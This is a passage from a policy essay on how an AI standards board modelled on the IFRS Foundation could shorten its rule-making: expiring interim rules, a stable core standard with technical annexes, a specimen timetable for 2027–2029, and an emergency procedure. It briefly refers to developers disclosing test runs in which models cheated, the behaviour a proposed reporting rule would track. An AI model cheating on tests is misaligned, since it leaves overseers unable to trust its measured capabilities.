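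AI developers would gain most from this shortcut, because their existing reports would define the problem. Issuing a short paper with 60 days for comment would preserve the step while cutting the wait in half.

### Interim rules that expire

A board could issue a simple rule quickly and replace it after proper consultation. The IFRS Foundation has no special procedure for standards with an expiry date, but an AI board would want one because interim rules can stay in force for years. In 2004 the IASB issued an interim insurance standard that let companies keep most of their existing methods. The standard had no expiry date, and companies had been using it for 18 years when its replacement took effect in January 2023.

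First choices also tend to last in AI policy. In the Carnegie study of California's law, Scott Singer and his co-authors expect the state's early decisions, such as how detailed developers' frameworks must be, to shape how it handles AI risk for years. An expiry date would force the board to defend an early choice before renewing it.

If the rule expires with nothing to replace it, a developer that dislikes it can get rid of it by delaying the full standard. The overseers could therefore allow one six-month extension, after a public vote, while the board finishes its work.

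The interim rule should contain only duties that are easy to undo and useful whatever the final standard requires. For example, it could require developers to keep their test logs and publish the number of runs in which they found cheating. It should not set a threshold for dangerous capability, because companies would design their tests around it within weeks.

### A stable core with technical annexes

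The board could also put lasting duties in a core standard and details that will soon go out of date in annexes. For the specimen requirement on cheating, the core would contain the duties to report all the results together and to explain the search. The annex would name the measure, the set of tasks and the minimum search. If time horizons stopped being a useful measure, the board could replace them in the annex without changing the core.

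The IFRS Foundation already makes a similar distinction for packages of minor improvements. A board can put unrelated small amendments in one draft, open for comment for at least 90 days, and need not consult beyond the letters it receives. These amendments can clarify wording, correct oversights or update a requirement, including a metric in the industry-based parts of a sustainability standard. They cannot add a principle or change an existing one. If the board needs several meetings to agree on an amendment, the Foundation treats this as a sign that the problem is too fundamental for this route.

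That limit is necessary but not enough, because a number in an annex can defeat the principle in the core. Suppose 60 of 600 test runs involved cheating. A developer required to search a random half of the runs would examine about 30 of the 60. If the board cut the minimum search to 1%, the developer would examine only six runs, with a 53% chance that none involved cheating. The core would still require a search, but readers would learn almost nothing from the report.

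A board should use the quick route only if readers could learn at least as much after the change as before. Any two board members should be able to require the full procedure for a proposed change. The staff should compare each new annex with the one from two years earlier, since several small changes can add up to a large one.

The SASB Standards, a set of voluntary sustainability metrics, are a partial precedent. A small group of ISSB members meets in private to draft them, and the full board ratifies them. This arrangement mainly saves the board's time, because drafts are still normally open for comment for 120 days. Private drafting would be a poor fit for an AI board, because developers would have the most to gain from influencing the details.

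### A specimen timetable

The following illustrative timetable assumes that a public authority has recognised the board and that its staff are in place by January 2027. This is optimistic, but a later start would not change the intervals.

| Date | Step | May the board shorten it? | Who gains from a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January–12 March 2027 | Interviews with paid users; lists of the records developers keep | No | Developers, who would define the problem |
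| 15 March–14 May | Discussion paper, 60 days for comment | No, it is already half the IASB's norm | Developers, and anyone with a solution ready |
| 15 March–14 April | Comments on an interim rule about logs and cheating runs | No, 30 days is the minimum | People with staff to reply |
| 17 May–25 June | Public debate and drafting | Yes, by meeting more often | Users, who get the standard sooner |
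| 1 June | Interim rule takes effect, to expire on 31 May 2028 | Yes, if developers already keep logs | Users and later reviewers |
| 28 June–27 September | Exposure draft, 13 weeks for comment | No | Developers and their trade associations |
| 12 July–27 August | Field test, with results published by the last day | Yes, with fewer teams, but not skipped | Developers that prefer loose wording |
| 28 September–19 November | Table of reasons, two weeks for corrections, public debate | Only the debate | Users, if the board merely works faster |
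| 22 November | Vote on the settled parts; contested parts open for comment until 21 January 2028 | No | Whoever won the late changes |
| 13 December | Core standard, first annex, reasons and effects analysis | No | The board, which would escape criticism |
| 1 April 2028 | Standard applies to newly released models | Yes, if the field test shows that developers are ready | Users |
| Each April and October from October 2028 | Revised annex, after 60 days for comment | To 30 days, with the overseers' approval | People who follow the board full-time |
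| 1 October 2029 | Review begins | It may start earlier but not later | Whoever expects a good verdict from early evidence |

Cuts to the steps that involve outsiders mostly favour developers. Users gain when the board and its staff do their own work faster, because developers have no common standard to follow until that work is finished. The 13 weeks for the exposure draft give the nurse enough time for her 40 hours, and she would have a month to use the field results.

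The interim rule would take effect 141 days after the start, by which time the leading model would have changed about three times. The full standard would take 446 days, or about nine changes. Removing the comment periods for both the discussion paper and the exposure draft would save 151 days but still leave six changes, so no acceptable cut to the process would let the board finish before the models change. The board therefore has to write a core that suits models nobody has built yet and leave the rest to the annexes.

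A serious incident could still call for a faster procedure. After an incident in August 2027, for example, the board could propose an emergency disclosure rule with seven days for comment if three-quarters of the overseers agreed. The rule should lapse after 180 days unless the board had put it through the normal procedure. Under such a limit, the IASB's amendment of October 2008 would have expired on 11 April 2009. Reversing that amendment would have been awkward for banks that had already changed their accounts, but a developer can stop making a disclosure when the rule requiring it lapses.
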